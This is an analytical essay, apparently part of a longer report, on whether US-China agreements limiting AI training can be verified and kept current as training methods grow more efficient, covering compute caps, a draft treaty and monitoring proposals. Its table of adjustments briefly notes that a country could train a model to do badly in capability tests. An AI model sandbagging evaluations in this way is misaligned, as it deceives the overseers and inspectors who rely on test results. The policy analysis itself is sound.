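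The sceptics also consider AI almost impossible to inspect. The same model can write a legal document or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. Sullivan supports negotiations, but he agrees that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and that the line between civilian and military uses is less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. So this objection does not depend on a low opinion of China.

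Limits on weapons have not always held. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending the pause in nuclear testing, and it carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

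The partial test ban worked better because it did not require trust. An atmospheric test releases radioactive dust that other countries can detect, as the United States did with a weather plane in 1949. Some American officers still worried about cheating, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered one argument that the Soviets might test weapons behind the moon. But the United States would probably have detected any violation large enough to matter, and could then have resumed its own tests.

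A limited AI agreement could work in the same way if a violation would be visible and the other country had time to respond. Everyone can see when a model's weights are published, but a country could train a more capable model in secret. When the lead is only a few months, the other country might discover that violation too late to respond.

The incident channel carries less risk than an unverified limit on training. If China stayed silent about an accident, Washington would be no worse off than without a channel, unless it had begun to treat silence as proof that no accidents had happened. The sceptics are right to doubt the training limit, but their argument is much weaker against a duty to warn.

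Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to an agreement is for the United States to deny China access to chips, expertise and other essential technology. This has the same weakness as an agreement, because it depends on enforcement. They describe smuggling through Singapore and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Even if the United States closed those routes, its advantage would shrink as China developed substitutes.

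China also has to decide whether the United States would keep its word. Since April 2025 the United States has tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. These reversals make it hard for China to know what it would get in return for a concession. A deal that each side can verify, and leave quickly if the other breaks it, would protect China from changes in American policy and the United States from Chinese cheating.

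## How further shocks would test an agreement

Unlike the agreements of 2026, most proposals for a stricter treaty would cap the compute a developer may use for training. Every improvement in training methods weakens such a cap, so a later shock could cause the failure of a treaty that an earlier shock made possible.

### Why proposals limit compute

Governments would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers can, however, estimate in advance how much compute a training run will use, measured in floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs).

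The chips are also hard to make in secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares their supply chain with that of nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it as models grew, but better training methods are a reason to lower it.

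### How better methods weaken a limit

At the central estimate of sixfold gains a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at half their top speed, could finish that training in 100 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gains | H100s needed, sixfold gains | H100s needed, threefold gains |
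|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 325 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 | 430 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 9 | 144 |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. If dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, inspectors who could find every dangerous site in the first year might miss some by the third.

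A limit of 10^26 may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than that. A colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute.

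Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a figure he uses for illustration, a limit of 10^26 would have blocked its training. But with sixfold gains, a developer could train an equally good model under the limit about seven months later.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling chips may still slow the progress that weakens the limit.

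### A draft treaty to stop development

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to control it. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would handle the details.

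| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run above 10^24 | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |
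| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Transfer to a declared site within 120 days |

The limit of 10^24 is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, or less than $2 million of computing at DeepSeek's prices. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins and to leave a margin for more efficient training methods. If research continued to improve efficiency sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 run within the limit after about 2.6 years. At the threefold rate Scher and colleagues use, that would take about 4.2 years.

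The treaty would let people own small clusters of chips, which would be too slow for much forbidden training. A set of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Officials would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

Companies could keep running existing models at the declared sites, but inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. One method is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for answering users but too slow for training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they could not verify what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

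Undeclared sites are a harder problem. To find them, the draft relies on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and other countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum. It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites.

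A veto would raise suspicion, and the draft allows a country with credible evidence of a violation to act alone. The country should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it could escalate to hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between rivals, except that members promise in advance not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its territory.

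### Limits on research

The treaty deals with better algorithms mainly by restricting the research that produces them. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train models across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body would also test the resulting models to find out how capable models trained with a given amount of compute have become.

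Critics can fairly object that this is intrusive and hard to check. A data centre can be detected by its heat and power use, but a researcher can keep a better training method in her head. Foreign officials would interview scientists and follow their careers, and some laboratories would have American and Chinese auditors on the premises. A government could also abuse such powers against its own citizens.

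Scher and colleagues support restricting research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea", because they think the alternative is worse. They argue that if methods keep improving, dangerous AI will require ever smaller computing clusters, until governments would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also jump with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate.

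They also think the checks are feasible because so few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments have some experience with such controls. American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, and in the 1990s an international centre found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists.

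The argument that a compute limit needs a research limit is convincing, but the case that governments could enforce a research limit is weaker. Its proponents admit that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Even DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists only 199 authors.

AI also does part of the research now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. When the treaty's drafters wrote in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and largely leave running models alone. Inspectors would now also have to check what those models were working on, which the drafters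 expected to be more invasive.

### Designs that let development continue

Belfield proposes licensing frontier training instead of stopping it. Companies would notify their government before a large run, report how they used their data centres and submit models to independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country enforced these rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries that passed this check import advanced chips.

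Auditors could monitor chips without seeing the work on them. One proposal is to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

Members would give up less under this design than under a ban, and they would get something in return. That benefit is greatest for dependent states, which have no other source of advanced chips, and smaller for China, which makes some of its own. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic gains would make the approach less attractive. In 2024 he thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was possible by 2030, which would put frontier training beyond almost any company. Kaplan's figures suggest that a developer can reach the frontier with far less compute than that projection implied.

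The AI Futures Project published a third design, Plan A, in July 2026. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly regulate AI and track 98.5 percent of chips. Development would continue into the mid-2030s and then pause at models as capable as human geniuses. Rodriguez and Cox, who present an interview about the plan, report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The plan's supporters reject a permanent halt because they expect it to collapse and the race to resume, perhaps in worse conditions (hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*).

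Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, model weights would stay inside guarded data centres, but almost all code and methods would be public. Companies would have less reason to race for a method that rivals would see at once, and outsiders could check the safety claims. But secret projects could read the same material. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 14 percent if researchers could not leave the site or send anything out.

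As backslashN points out, publishing the methods was supposed to be safe because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If the world had computing power equal to ten million H100s and governments missed 1.5 percent of it, the equivalent of 150,000 chips would go unwatched. A secret project would need only 8 percent of those to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The plan's defenders reply that such a project could not keep pace with the open ones. That is probably true, but a project well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

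### Ways to adjust a limit

Negotiators could try to keep an agreement up to date in several ways, and each would require the parties to reveal something different.

| Adjustment | What a party must reveal | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A compute limit that falls on a schedule | Its chips and training runs | Hide a cluster, or split a run among small sites |
| A limit on tested capabilities | The model itself, or at least access to it | Train the model to do badly in tests |
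| A review after a new result | The compute and methods behind the result | Keep the result secret |
| A duty to notify | That it has made an advance, and how large | Stay silent, or describe the advance as minor |

A falling limit is the simplest option, but it soon becomes impossible to enforce. If the limit of 10^24 operations fell sixfold a year to match better methods, it would reach 10^22 after about 2.6 years and forbid work that 16 chips can do in a week. Negotiators would also have to guess how fast methods would improve. If the limit fell threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, after three years developers could do eight times as much within the limit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration in April 2024, and a schedule based on the years before it would probably have been too lenient.

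A limit on tested capabilities avoids this problem because it applies however the developer trained the model. But the test comes after training, when a dangerous model may already exist, and the result depends on how much computing the model may use during the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that AI agents could solve harder tasks when they were allowed more computing. A model could therefore pass the official test and later exceed the limit when a customer let it use more.

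In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure, available before reinforcement learning, of how poorly a model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows, so better methods would not weaken this limit as they would a limit on compute. However, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

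Reviews are useful when a new result comes too suddenly for a schedule to handle. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change, and whichever had benefited from the new result would have a reason to do so. The emergency power would also work better after a single dramatic result than during a gradual acceleration, which would take more than 30 days to confirm. The regular review conferences would be three years apart, long enough for sixfold annual gains to compound to a 216-fold gain.

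A duty to notify could build on the existing incident channel, but governments would have to disclose more. A rival would learn from any report of a better training method that the method exists, and could copy it from a full explanation. Governments could instead report figures that show the pace of progress. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute, with outside evaluators working inside the company to check the figures. These might give a few months' warning without revealing a method, provided that China and the United States each trusted the evaluators in the other's companies.

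### When a party would want to leave

A secret advance is the most dangerous shock for an agreement between rivals. If one country found a method that made training ten times more efficient, it could stay under a limit of 10^24 FLOP and still build what would take anyone else 10^25. It would do better to stay in the treaty and keep the method secret than to leave, because leaving requires 12 months' notice and the surrender or destruction of the departing country's large chip clusters.

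The other country is more likely to leave. If it suspected the advance, it would face the commitment problem and might prefer to act first. Such suspicion has ended arms treaties before, as when the United States withdrew in 2019 from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

The chips that a treaty allows would make a sudden exit more tempting. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days if its owner removed the inspectors' restrictions. Under the draft treaty, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so about half of those 12 days could pass before the council took up the case. *Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's description of such chips as "dry tinder" that could quickly feed a race if the agreement broke down.

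The draft treaty lets the council cap chip production, which would limit the hardware available to exploit a sudden advance in AI. The proposal also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would be a strong deterrent, but each government would have to accept that its rival could disable much of its AI during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

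If a powerful open-weight model were released, both countries could download it, so it would change their relative strength less than a secret advance, although the one with more chips could run more copies. Either country might be tempted to leave an agreement because it felt that restraint no longer made it safer. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, and would forbid only large-scale further training. An agreement would therefore need to cover publication as well as training from the start.

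An outsider that catches up might even bring the members closer together. The same authors thought in 2025 that a pact between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. That is close to the 2.6 years a follower with a hundredth of the compute would need at the sixfold rate. The two countries could respond by cutting off the outsider's chips, which neither could do as effectively alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal and its 2006 nuclear test, after which the UN Security Council, including both the United States and China, imposed sanctions.

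Cooperation would be harder if the outsider was an ally of one member, because the other might suspect a secret joint project. It would also be harder if the outsider needed few chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, commenters disagreed about whether a small laboratory could find a new way to build superintelligence without massive amounts of compute. If one did, Washington and Beijing would both want to stop it, but they could not use their registers of large data centres to find it.
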